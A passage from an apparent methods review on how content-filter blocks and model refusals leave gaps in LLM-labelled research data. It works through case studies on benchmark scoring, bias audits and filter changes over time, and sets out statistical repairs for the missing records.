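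The missing verdicts had little effect on the national totals. Of the 5,323 inputs, 96 had no usable verdict, either because of a block or because the script couldn't parse the answer. The researchers recalculated each country's share of harmful videos, counting all the missing ones first as harmless and then as harmful.

| Country | Reported share | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
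| Italy | 35.5% | 35.0% | 36.5% |
| Sweden | 28.0% | 27.5% | 29.5% |
| France | 27.0% | 26.5% | 28.4% |

Italy ranks first whatever the missing videos contained. The researchers say that the missing videos don't change the order of the other two countries either, but those countries' possible ranges overlap. If every missing French video was harmful and every missing Swedish one was harmless, France would rank above Sweden, by 28.4% to 27.5%.

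Gemini's labelling mistakes were a bigger problem than the blocks. On 290 videos that people had also labelled, it correctly flagged 52 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 190. Its labels would put the harmful share at 26% instead of 34%, an error several times larger than any the missing videos could cause in the national totals. The blocks might matter more for nudity alone, but the study has too few blocked videos to tell.

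### A large loss in a study of names

In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) could measure the bias directly because they had the true answers for the missing records. Social scientists often infer people's race from their names, for example to study who gets cited or hired. The team tested language models and older tools on 19,998 voters in North Carolina, where voters can state their race when they register. The sample had 5,000 white, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters, plus 2,000 who gave another answer. The team gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each voter's full name and country and told it to reply with a category or "Unknown".

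Haiku looked like the most accurate tool when the comparison covered only the voters it labelled. The table compares it with pyethnicity, a classifier trained on voter files, for the 17,998 voters in the four main categories.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | pyethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| Voters labelled (coverage) | 50.5% | 100% |
| Correct among the voters each tool labelled | 89.3% | 78.5% |
| Correct on the 9,088 voters that both labelled | 89.3% | 90.0% |
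| Correct when pyethnicity labels only its most confident cases, as many as Haiku | 89.3% | 94.1% |
| Correct labels as a share of all voters | 45.1% | 78.5% |

Haiku mostly labelled the names that were easy to classify. Pyethnicity correctly classified 90.0% of the voters Haiku labelled, but only 66.6% of those Haiku did not label.

The missing labels also changed the apparent make-up of the sample. Haiku gave no usable label for 75% of Black voters and 68% of white voters, compared with 29% of Asian and 18% of Hispanic voters. A quarter of the sample was Black, but only 9.7% of Haiku's labels were. With about half the labels missing, worst-case bounds are too wide to help much, since they would put the Black share between about 5% and 56%.

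Pipal and colleagues then used Haiku's labels to estimate the difference in average age between white and Black voters. White voters in the sample were 54.4 years old on average and Black voters 50.1, a true gap of 4.3 years. Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years, so a researcher using them would have reported a gap of about 10.3 years. Because Pipal and colleagues knew everyone's race, they could separate the effect of missing labels from the effect of wrong ones. They recalculated the gap using the voters' true race, but only for the voters Haiku had labelled. Leaving out the unlabelled voters added 4.4 years to the gap, and Haiku's wrong labels accounted for the rest of the error.

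The bias arose because the missing Black voters were older than average. Those Haiku labeled "Unknown" averaged 55.0 years old. The team suggests that distinctive first names may be more common among younger people, which would make older Black voters harder to identify, but they could not confirm this in the study. Explicit refusals had the opposite effect because the Black voters affected were younger, averaging 47.5 years old. Dropping only them would have narrowed the gap by 1.3 years.

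This study shows how selective gaps distort an estimate, but it isn't evidence about provider-side filters. The prompt offered "Unknown" as an option, and those answers accounted for 29% of all voters. Another 21% were explicit refusals. This category included empty replies, some of which could have been blocks, but the team did not count blocks separately. Most of the bias in the age gap came from the "Unknown" answers. A filter's blocks would also distort an estimate if they were related to what the researcher measures, but the direction and size of the distortion could be quite different.

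### Repairs and what they assume

In the invented example, the true share is 10% for both group A and group B, so the example can be used to compare the common repairs. Of the posts the filter blocked, the second model in the table correctly flags 90% of the hateful ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| Repair | Group A | Group B | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the blocked posts | 7.3% | 9.6% | The filter blocks hateful and other posts equally often |
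| Weight the labelled posts by group | 7.3% | 9.6% | Within a group, blocked and labelled posts contain the same share of hate |
| Label the blocked posts with a second model | 9.9% | 10.1% | The second model is accurate on blocked posts |
| Have people label the blocked posts | 10.0% | 10.0% | The coders are right |
| Report worst-case bounds | 7.0–10.9% | 9.5–10.9% | The labels already obtained are right |

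**Weighting** counts each labelled post more heavily to make up for similar posts that are missing. For group A, each labelled post would count as 10,000/9,610 posts. This restores the group to its original size but leaves the share of hate at 7.3%, because hateful and acceptable posts receive the same weight. Similarly, weighting by race can't correct Haiku's age gap, because the missing Black voters differ from those who remain.

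Weighting on more detailed variables can help. If the filter blocks some posts with slurs and lets others through, the labelled ones can represent the blocked ones, provided both are equally likely to be hateful. But if it blocks every post above a threshold, no labelled post resembles the missing ones, so none can be weighted to represent them. Standard multiple imputation, which fills each gap with several plausible values, also assumes that the data are missing at random. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) says that the dominant practice in survey research is to weight as if nonresponse were completely random, and calls this implausible for voluntary surveys.

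**A second model** doesn't need to be very good when few posts are missing. In the table, it shrinks the false gap between the groups from 2.4 points to about 0.3. If it recognised only half of the blocked hateful posts, the estimates would be 8.7% and 9.9%, which is still better than dropping the blocked posts. It only helps if it returns an answer, though, and another provider's filter may block many of the same posts. An open-weight model on the researcher's own computer avoids the provider's filter, but the model may still refuse.

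Using a second model to label the posts a filter blocks can bias the results. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that each model makes different kinds of errors, and that a regression on a model's labels is unbiased only if the errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. If the filter blocks more posts about one group, the second model labels more of the posts about that group, and a difference between the models can look like a difference between the groups.

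The voter study tested this repair on real data and found that it improved one estimate but worsened another from the same dataset. Filling in Haiku's missing labels with pyethnicity's reduced the error in the age gap from 6.0 years to about 0.1. But it made the estimate of the party gap worse. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of white voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Haiku's labels alone understated this gap by 19.1 points, and the combined labels understated it by 26.2 because pyethnicity added its own errors on the hardest names.

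*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* uses a second model more cautiously, treating its judgments as extra evidence about the missing values without assuming they are correct. For example, when a customer leaves no rating, a model can evaluate the chat transcript. The method allows for judgments that are perfect, consistently biased or pure noise. A model could evaluate the text of a post blocked by a filter in the same way, although nobody seems to have tried this.

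Human labelling is the most direct repair when the text still exists. The researcher in the example would need labels for 530 of the 20,000 posts, though a random sample of the blocked posts may be enough. If people read 100 of the 390 blocked posts about group A, they should find about 77 hateful ones, and the estimate for the whole group would be 10.0%, give or take 0.3 points. That range is much narrower than the worst-case bounds of 7.0% to 10.9%. The estimate still depends on the coders' judgment, and people often disagree about hate speech. The coders would also have to read some of the most abusive posts in the corpus, which is work that researchers hoped to avoid by using a model.

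The hand-labelled sample also provides estimates of b1 and b0, which the researcher can use to correct the observed odds by multiplying them by (1 − b0)/(1 − b1). The estimates apply only to similar posts and to that filter at that time.

**Bounds** need the fewest assumptions but give a range instead of a single answer. Researchers who find the range too wide can add an assumption about how different the missing posts are. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) describes this approach for a survey with non-response, using the ratio of the odds among the missing cases to the odds among the observed ones. Suppose a researcher assumes that the odds of hate are between 1 and 50 times as high among the blocked posts about group A as among the labelled ones. The possible share of hate then runs from 7.3% to 10.1%. The true ratio in the example is about 42, so this range contains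 the true share. With a maximum ratio of 10, the range would have ended at 8.7%, below the true share.

None of these repairs can recover text that the model never delivered. In the earlier example of hostile sentences about Muslims, after one attempt the team had 100 harsh sentences, 400 mild ones and 500 blocks. A second model would write different sentences, so the team can say only that between 10% and 60% of the drafts were harsh, depending on how many of the blocked ones were.

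## How researchers score blocked items

When a filter blocks an item, researchers testing a model against human labels have the correct answer but no model answer to compare with it, so they must decide how to score the item. There are at least six ways to do this. Researchers often report their method only in an appendix, although in one study the choice of method moved a model from fourth place to first.

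### One test, several scores

Suppose a test contains 1,000 posts, half of them hateful. The provider's filter blocks 100 posts, 80 hateful and 20 harmless. The model labels the other 900 and gets 810 right, with a 10% error rate on both hateful and harmless posts.

| Treatment of the 100 blocked posts | Accuracy | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90% | 90% | 10% |
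| Count them as wrong | 81% | 75.6% | 13.6% |
| Count them as hateful | 89% | 91.6% | 13.6% |
| Count them as harmless | 83% | 75.6% | 9.6% |

If the researcher drops the blocked posts, the score measures the model's accuracy on the posts that the filter lets through. This is the natural choice for someone who wants to know how capable the model is. But the remaining posts may be easier than the full set, in which case the score overstates the model's ability.

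Counting the blocked posts as wrong gives the share of posts for which a customer receives a correct label, so the 81% describes the deployed service, including its filter. It's a poor measure of the model's ability because the model may never have received the 100 blocked posts.

The last two rows also describe a deployed service, and which row applies depends on what the service does with blocked posts. A platform that hides every post that triggers the filter treats a block as a "hateful" label, and it catches 91.6% of the hateful posts. A platform that hides only the posts the model labels "hateful" leaves the blocked ones up and catches 75.6%. Both accuracy figures depend on which posts the filter blocked. If 50 of the 100 blocked posts had been harmless, both rules would have been 86% accurate.

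In safety tests made up of requests that a model should decline, researchers can count a block as a safe refusal. This makes sense for measuring what a user can get out of the whole service, but a good score may then be due to the filter and not the model's training.

The researcher can also send the 100 blocked posts to another provider. If that provider sells the same model behind a weaker filter, the result is close to what the model would score on the full test. The final accuracy could range from 81% to 91%, depending on the new answers.

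The sixth option matters when a study compares models. Suppose a second model answers all 1,000 posts and gets 860 right, including 50 of the 100 that the first model's filter blocked. If the researcher drops the blocked posts from the first model's score, the first model leads 90% to 86%. If the researcher counts them as wrong, the first model trails 81% to 86%. Under the sixth option, the researcher scores both models only on the 900 posts that both answered, and they tie with 810 right each.

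### Dropping blocks or counting them as errors

Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) published their results both ways in *CRADLE BENCH*. They tested 15 models on 600 Reddit posts that clinicians had labelled for crises such as suicidal thoughts, rape and child abuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid answer for 14 of the posts, and the API logs listed prohibited content as the reason. The table compares Gemini's two sets of scores with those of the two other commercial models. An exact match means the model gave a post all the right labels and no others, and recall is the share of the clinicians' labels that the model found.

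| | Exact match | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked posts dropped | 78.2% | 88.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, blocked posts counted as errors | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 87.3% |

The main text uses the first row and reports that Gemini has the highest recall. When blocked posts count as errors, Gemini has the lowest recall of the three, so the main text's claim holds only for the 586 posts that were not blocked. The appendix includes both rows.

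The filter blocked 14 posts, only 2.3% of the total, but they were not a random sample. The paper's recall figures for each label make it possible to work out which labels the filter removed. The blocked posts carried 21 labels: seven for sexual harassment, seven for rape, six for child abuse and one for no crisis. The test lost no labels for suicide, self-harm or domestic violence, but it lost 15% of its 40 child-abuse labels, so Gemini's published score for child abuse excludes those cases.

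Which score to use depends on the reader's purpose. A charity that wants to find children at risk should count blocks as errors, because a block can miss a child just as a wrong answer can. A researcher who wants to know whether Gemini can interpret such posts learns more from the 586 it answered, provided the write-up includes the topics of the other 14.

Blocks can change a score more when it comes from head-to-head comparisons. *MedAlign* (2023) tested models on 303 questions and instructions that clinicians wrote about patients' electronic health records. Azure's filter stopped GPT-4 from answering 44 of them, and the script saved an error message in place of each answer. An automatic metric then scored every model's answers, and each model's win rate was the share of comparisons it won.

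| Model | Win rate, all 303 | Win rate, 259 without blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, several passes over the record | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, up to 32,768 tokens | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4, up to 2,048 tokens | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Over all 303 items, the GPT-4 version with the largest context window tied for fourth place. Without the blocked items, it came first, as it had when clinicians ranked the answers of six of the models. Because the models were scored against each other, an error message lowered one model's score and raised its rivals' scores. The version limited to 2,048 tokens scored the same with or without the blocked items. It received much less of each record, which presumably gave the filter less to flag.

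Some scripts save error messages as answers, and an automatic metric will score them like any other text. Some researchers retry before excluding an item. In *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection* (2024), which used GPT-4o on Azure, some examples triggered the filter even at its most lenient ordinary setting, and other replies came back empty. The researchers resent the prompt once and, if the second reply was also empty, left the example out of the evaluation. They omitted 28 of 500 validation examples.

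The most extreme case so far is *EnigmaForge*, the benchmark of hidden puzzles in which filters blocked 585 of Claude Fable 5.1's 600 attempts. Its main leaderboard ranks models by their average F1 over all 600 items, with blocked items counted as zero. F1 here penalizes both missing and wrong facts. Anthropic's models rank very differently when the average includes only the items each model answered.

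| Model | Blocked | Average over all 600 items | Average over answered items (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 0.02 | at least 0.96 |

Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, outscores four stronger models over all items because no filter blocked it, but it ranks last when only answered items count. The ranking over all items is still the useful one for a customer who needs puzzles of this kind solved, since a model that answers only 14 of 600 items leaves nearly all of them unsolved.

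The second ranking has problems too. Fable 5.1's average is based on 14 items, which is too few to place the model precisely. Those items included some of the hardest puzzles, so the filter had not let through only easy ones. Opus 5's average leaves out all the items that stated the puzzle in formal notation, because the model refused that whole format.

*EnigmaForge* marks the scores of heavily blocked models as lower bounds but still ranks models by those scores, which puts Fable 5.1 last. It argues that any benchmark that scores refusals as failures has a "hidden filter-survival axis", meaning that each model's rank partly reflects how often a filter stopped it. The numbers support this, at least for models with many blocks. On a benchmark where filters block one item in a thousand, the effect would be too small to notice.

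### Counting a block as an answer

In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) applied Chou and colleagues' rule to memes, saving each block as a "yes". Their follow-up test casts doubt on the rule, which is tempting in any study of hate speech.

In one study, researchers asked GPT-4o mini, through OpenAI's own API, whether each of 500 memes was hateful. Of the 487 replies they could process, 144 were refusals. They recorded each refusal as "hateful" because they assumed that OpenAI's safety filters react to content that breaks its policy on hate speech. They also gave each refusal a confidence of 0.9, since one of their measures uses the model's stated confidence.

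The researchers then sent the image from each refused meme again, without the text. The model refused 72 of the 144 images and described the rest. The refused images included a neutral picture of a Pride parade, a photograph of Ethiopian Jews and a popular picture of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio. The full memes may well have been hateful, but a refusal isn't evidence of that if the picture alone was enough to cause it. At least one refused meme was harmless according to the dataset's label. It showed a diagram of evolution with a caption about Indians after 15 August 1947, the date of India's independence.

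The paper offers only weak evidence for attributing the refusals to separate image and text filters. The replies it quotes are ordinary sentences such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", which is how refusals from the model itself usually look. The test also attributed a refusal to the text whenever the image passed on its own, so it couldn't detect memes that the model refused because of the combination of image and text.

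The published results don't make clear whether they include the 144 refusals coded as hateful. According to the text, the main metrics cover only the 343 memes that the model answered. But the counts of right and wrong answers add up to 487, the total with refusals, although they are captioned as excluding them. These counts show 217 memes marked as hateful, of which 113 were, for a precision of 52%. If the refusals are included, they make up 144 of those 217, and at least 31 of the 104 false alarms come from coding refusals as hateful. Selvanayagam and Kurti take the low precision as a sign that the model flags memes too aggressively, but it may partly result from how they coded refusals.

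The rule of counting every blocked post as hateful works better if the researcher first reads a sample of the blocked posts to see what share are hateful. If 80 of 100 are, as in the worked example, the rule mislabels the other 20. If a filter over-blocks neutral posts about a minority, most of the rule's false alarms will be posts about that minority.

Some tasks have no suitable label for a blocked answer. For *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (2024), an early study of Gemini, Buscemi and Proverbio had models rate the mood of a text's writer from 1 to 10. They used 20 short texts in ten languages and ran each one several times. They left on Gemini Pro's filter, which was on by default at the time. Any number for a blocked answer would have been arbitrary, so they excluded blocked answers to avoid lowering the ratings.

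Leaving blocked runs out of the averages was sensible, but it meant that some averages were based on very few ratings. The filter blocked almost every run of a text about a restaurant where the food was good but the waiter shot someone, so Gemini's average rating for it has a wide confidence interval. Another text was a sarcastic remark about eating where the neighbourhood bullies hang out. The filter blocked all ten runs in Japanese and none in Chinese. Gemini's average for that text across languages therefore includes no Japanese ratings, while ChatGPT's does, so the two averages cover different sets of languages.

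Safety tests report a lower rate of harmful responses when they count blocked requests as refusals than when they exclude them. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed detailed biomedical information in 21.5% of 480 requests when the 93 blocked requests were counted as refusals, and in 26.6% when they were excluded. A company deciding whether to deploy the service can use the lower figure, but someone who plans to run the model without that filter needs the higher one. Even the higher figure may be too low, because the blocked requests might have produced more disclosures than average.

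### Using another provider or only the shared items

Researchers can keep a test complete by sending blocked items to another API. In *IRONIC*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Anantha Ramakrishnan and Lee (2025) tested ways of prompting models to detect sarcasm in posts that combine an image and a caption. They ran GPT-4o on Azure with a custom filter that blocked only high-severity content, but the filter still flagged, or the model rejected, more than 50 images. The researchers reran those items through OpenAI's own API and got answers.

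The two test sets contain 3,413 items, so the reruns made up roughly 1.5% of the total and probably had little effect on the results. Both companies sell the same model, so this is about as good as a substitution can be, but it isn't a perfect match. The researchers used a version dated November 2024 on Azure, but they describe the one on OpenAI's API only as the public version of GPT-4o. They also don't separate filter blocks from model refusals. If the model itself declined an item on Azure and then answered it on OpenAI's API, the difference might come from chance rather than the filter.

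When filters block different items for different models, researchers can compare the models on the items they all answered. Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Visual Affect Analysis* to check their main results. They asked 16 models to predict the emotions people feel when looking at pictures from three collections, which participants in psychology studies had already rated. Gemini 2.5 Flash's filter blocked 88 of the 1,676 pictures, and GPT-4.1's blocked 34. Three newer models from the same companies answered every item, including pictures with nudity.

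The main table scores each model only on the pictures it could process. On the largest collection, which has 692 pictures, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66.9 on 634 of them, and the newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.5 on all of them. This comparison understates the newer model's lead. On the same 634 pictures, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71.8, which makes its lead 4.9 points instead of 1.6.

The newer model's score rose when the researchers removed the 58 blocked pictures, so those pictures were harder than average. The older model had not been scored on them because the filter blocked them. This result fits Nowicki and colleagues' suspicion that filtered models are tested on a less intense set of pictures. Their overall conclusions still held up when they compared models on identical pictures. The only models that changed rank were too close to separate statistically.

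Comparing models on a common subset is fair, but it covers only items that no filter blocks. A study of how people respond to nudity or violence could lose the pictures it was designed around. The subset also shrinks with each heavily filtered model added to the comparison. In *EnigmaForge*, scoring only the items that all 25 models answered would have left at most 14 of the 600, and one model's filter would have determined which items the other 24 were scored on. Excluding that model and reporting it separately would be more informative.

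### Refusals in tests of bias

Tests of bias raise a further difficulty, because a refusal may itself be the unequal treatment the researcher is looking for. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to refusals in these tests. The study ran three small open-weight models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral) without a commercial provider's API, so the refusals came from the models themselves and not from a provider's filter.

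The researchers gave the models two sets of prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental-health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. The other asked what to do in situations such as allocating housing assistance. Each set produced 360 responses. The researchers found 154 refusals among the 720 responses, all from Llama.

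| Llama's refusals | American | North Korean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about feelings | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 2.15 |
| Questions about actions | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 1.76 |

Many bias audits drop refusals before scoring because a sentence like "I can't assist with that" contains nothing to score. In this case, dropping them would have removed almost every Llama response about what to do for a North Korean. An auditor who saw only the remaining responses would not know that the model had refused to help one group far more often than the other.

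The obvious remedy is to include the refusals in the analysis, so Kashif and colleagues scored all 154 with seven bias-measuring tools. Two were word lists, one was a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four were language models acting as judges. The next table shows the bias score for North Koreans divided by the score for Americans. A higher ratio means the tool found more bias in responses about North Koreans relative to those about Americans.

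| Tool | Feelings, refusals dropped | Feelings, refusals included | Actions, refusals dropped | Actions, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex (word list) | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama as judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral as judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | none flagged | none flagged |

Apart from HurtLex, every tool in the table that gave a ratio measured less bias against North Koreans when refusals were included. These tools score most refusals as unbiased, so each refusal lowers its group's average and makes that group look better treated. The three models together gave 180 responses about feelings for each nationality. Llama refused 43 of those about North Koreans and 20 of those about Americans. If every refusal scores zero, the North Korean average falls by 24% and the American average by 11%, which reduces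 the ratio between them by about 14%.

HurtLex seemed to detect the problem only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on HurtLex's list of hurtful words. Every refusal therefore counted as hurtful. When the researchers removed that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell back to 0.77 and 0.97.

The three remaining tools were no help. The toxicity classifier flagged none of the refusals, and two judges based on Gemma flagged most responses of any kind. In 10 of the 17 refusals that the Llama judge flagged, its explanation described the refusal itself as unequal service. But the inequality is a difference in how often the model refuses each group, which even a more accurate judge couldn't detect by reading one response at a time. The Llama judge also described refusals that concerned Americans as unequal service.

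A difference in punctuation distorted the researchers' count of refusals. Their script searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, but Llama used a curly one in 20 of its refusals about North Koreans, so the script counted those as normal answers. It found 71 refusals to the questions about actions instead of 91, which lowered the ratio between the two groups from 1.76 to 1.15. An audit with that script would have reported a small gap instead of a large one. Many studies find refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the same mistake could easily occur elsewhere.

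False matches caused a smaller error in the other direction. The script marked four substantive answers about feelings as refusals because the phrase appeared partway through. All four concerned North Koreans, and including them would have raised the ratio from 2.15 to 2.25. The researchers caught the mistakes by reading every match in that set.

They recommend that audits report both the refusal rate for each group and the bias score among responses that answer the question. They would also categorize answers that begin with a disclaimer separately. Among the scored answers about feelings, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a reminder that the model is an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Grouping disclaimers with refusals would have hidden part of this gap.

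The same approach would work for blocks by a provider-side filter, with a third rate for each group to separate blocks from model refusals. If a script checks the empty text of a blocked reply against a list of hurtful words, it will find none, and the most-blocked group will look better treated.

It is unclear how often refusals distort bias audits in practice, because all the refusals in this study came from one small model, and the larger models that most researchers use may behave differently. The choice of countries also complicates the result, since Llama may have refused because it associated North Korea with international sanctions, not because of prejudice against North Koreans.

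## Why the same study can give different results later or elsewhere

Other researchers can repeat a study by running the analysis again on the first team's saved answers, or by sending the same texts to the same model again. Filters can make the results differ only in the second case. Saved labels don't change, so the same code produces the same percentages, along with any error that the blocked records caused. New answers come from a service that the provider may have changed since the first study, so a post that was blank in the first dataset may now have a label, or the reverse.

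If the first team didn't save the model's answers, nobody can recover them. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers can't find out how a model would have answered a question last year if nobody asked it then.

Filter changes are especially likely to mislead studies that track a trend. In the earlier invented example, the filter lowered the observed share of hate in posts about group A from 10% to 7.3%. Suppose the researcher labels new posts every year and the provider switches the filter off after the first year. The observed share then rises back to 10%, and the researcher reports that hate has grown by more than a third, although the actual share has not changed.

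### Google's default went from strict to off

Google's documentation shows how much a default can change. The PaLM API, which came before the Gemini API, sorted text into six categories. According to a table on an undated Google page, the default settings blocked text with even a low probability of harm in two categories, "derogatory" (harmful comments about people's identity) and "toxic" (rude or profane text). For sexual, violent, dangerous and medical content, blocking began at medium probability. The page's introduction, however, gives medium as the default for all six categories. If the table is right, a study of racist posts faced a stricter default filter than a study of violence. Google did list toxicity classifiers among the applications that might need looser settings.

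By July 2024, Google had set the Gemini API's default filter to medium for all four adjustable categories, and the filter checked prompts as well as answers. On 24 September 2024, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced two new versions of Gemini 1.5 to which Google would not apply the filters by default. The table shows how these defaults treat a post that attacks someone's identity, depending on the probability of harm that Google's classifier gives it.

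| Documented default | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM API (undated) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Gemini API, July 2024 | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Gemini 1.5 "-002" models, September 2024 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Gemini 2.5 and later, October 2026 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Some researchers could have moved from the second row to the third without editing their code. A script can request a model by a name ending in "-latest", which points to the provider's current version. *Updated production-ready Gemini models* (Willison, 2024) reported that these names would switch to the new versions within a few days, and that anyone who wanted the old versions had to use names ending in "-001". A script that used "-latest" and left the safety settings alone could have labelled half a corpus with the filter on and the other half with it off. Because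 the model changed at the same time, and Google said the new versions also refused less often, a researcher who noticed fewer blanks could not have told how much of the drop came from the filter change.

Anyone who repeats the early Gemini study of sentiment on a current model, without touching the settings, will start with the filter off.

Google's definitions of the categories also changed. In July 2024, it defined "hate speech" as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane", which is how it had defined "toxic" for the PaLM API, and it put comments about people's identity under "harassment". By October 2026, it defined hate speech as content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes. Two papers could therefore both report a hate-speech filter set to medium but describe different filters. Outsiders cannot check whether Google changed the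 classifier or only rewrote its description.

### Blocks that appear or vanish without a settings change

A provider can also retrain or adjust a filter without changing any settings. Most of the evidence for this is anecdotes from support forums, and readers can't check what else changed.

Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, described a product that used GPT-4 on Azure to convert incident reports into structured data. Some reports mentioned injuries. In July 2025 the filter began to block one prompt for suspected self-harm about 60% of the time, even when the report was identical. A couple of weeks later, the same prompt passed every time with the same model and filter settings. Donoher suspected an update to the filter and asked for a list of changes. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft publishes no such list and can adjust the classifiers without changing the API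 version.

The 60% figure matters as much as the later recovery. In July, a researcher who sent that report once would have got an answer or a blank more or less by chance, possibly because the filter was reacting to the model's output, which varies between attempts.

In January 2026, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (Lee, 2026) reported a similar change at LG Electronics. The filter had earlier graded two Korean requests, one for the latest IT news and one for news about Yemen, as high for violence and blocked them. It now graded them low and let them through, although Lee's team had not changed its configuration. The high violence grade for a question about IT news was almost certainly a mistake, so the change looks like an improvement, but Lee worried that the team could no longer predict what the filter would do. According to Microsoft's closing message, staff supplied filter settings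 that blocked the prompts and answered questions about two default configurations. The message doesn't confirm that the filter had changed, so a difference in configuration remains possible.

Some Google users have reported that text was blocked even with the adjustable safety filters off. In *Safety Settings Block None no longer allowing certain safe content*, a user who summarised podcast transcripts with Gemini 1.5 Pro reported new blocks in the past week on the same transcript, with every filter set to "Block none". Another user replied that Google had updated the model near the end of May, when many people noticed new restrictions. In *Safety Settings Error*, Pierrot_Sala complained that a separate filter, which customers can't switch off, was blocking a lot of text on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

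### Measuring the same pages again and again

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* provides more systematic evidence. It describes AI Watchman, a system that prompts models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, from gun policy to religion, and records which pages they refuse to repeat. It uses a fixed version of each page so that later edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results. The system sends the pages to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek about every two weeks, and also sends DeepSeek a Chinese translation.

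Average refusal rates for the encyclopedia pages were low in September 2025. The last column shows how many pages a model refused in some rounds but not in others.

| Model | Average refusal rate | Pages with inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 173 (5.5%) |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 62 (2.0%) |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 7 (0.2%) |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 3 (0.1%) |

GPT-4.1 refused about 122 pages per round (3.9%), but its response changed on 173 pages. Two teams that ran the same test a month apart could therefore report similar totals but lose different pages. DeepSeek refused nearly the same pages each time. Its refusals often came as the error message "Content Exists Risk", which suggests a filter, while GPT-4.1's were all written replies. DeepSeek may be more consistent because a classifier should give identical text the same score until the provider changes something,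 whereas a model's wording is partly random. The study didn't test this explanation.

About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the length of the page as a reason, although the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. From 15 August 2025, the script shortened the page after such a refusal and tried again, so some of the changes in GPT-4.1's figures over time may come from the script.

The study's best-known findings are sudden increases in refusal rates on two topics. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%. In the week of 2 September, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate for abortion reached 30% a week later. OpenAI had not announced a policy change on either topic.

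Each topic has at most ten pages, so the jump on Israel amounts to four pages or fewer, and GPT-5's jump on abortion to two ("History of abortion" and "Medical abortion"). The system also sends each page only once per round. To see how much chance mattered, the researchers sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Page | Outright refusals in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| History of abortion | 100 |
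| Abortion | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | 0 |

In the remaining 12 attempts on "Abortion", the model avoided the task without refusing. "Anti-abortion movements" is the most instructive case because GPT-4.1 had not refused it in the regular rounds. If the model refuses a page three times out of four, a single attempt has a one-in-four chance of missing the refusal. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion probably increased. They published no such check for Israel, and Metaxa and Engler, one of whom worked on AI Watchman, later wrote only that the rate "may have substantially increased". They also report that GPT-5's refusals about abortion returned to their earlier level a week later, so a researcher who collected data during that week would have got an unusual dataset.

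Both increases look like model refusals, and neither is evidence of a change in a provider-side filter. GPT-4.1 never returned an error code in this study, and GPT-5's refusals of the abortion pages included explanations in ordinary sentences, which mentioned, for instance, "potentially dangerous procedural details". Such refusals leave the same gaps in a dataset as blocks do, and a fixed filter setting wouldn't have prevented them.

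A rerun can also replace a missing record with a false one, which a script that counts only refusals would record as an improvement. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on Taiwan. In April, it returned a different text instead of the page, describing Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China".

The researchers estimate that monitoring these models weekly would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in API fees, and that repeating each request often enough to measure chance variation could multiply that by a hundred. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, they had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases because the newer model words its refusals differently.

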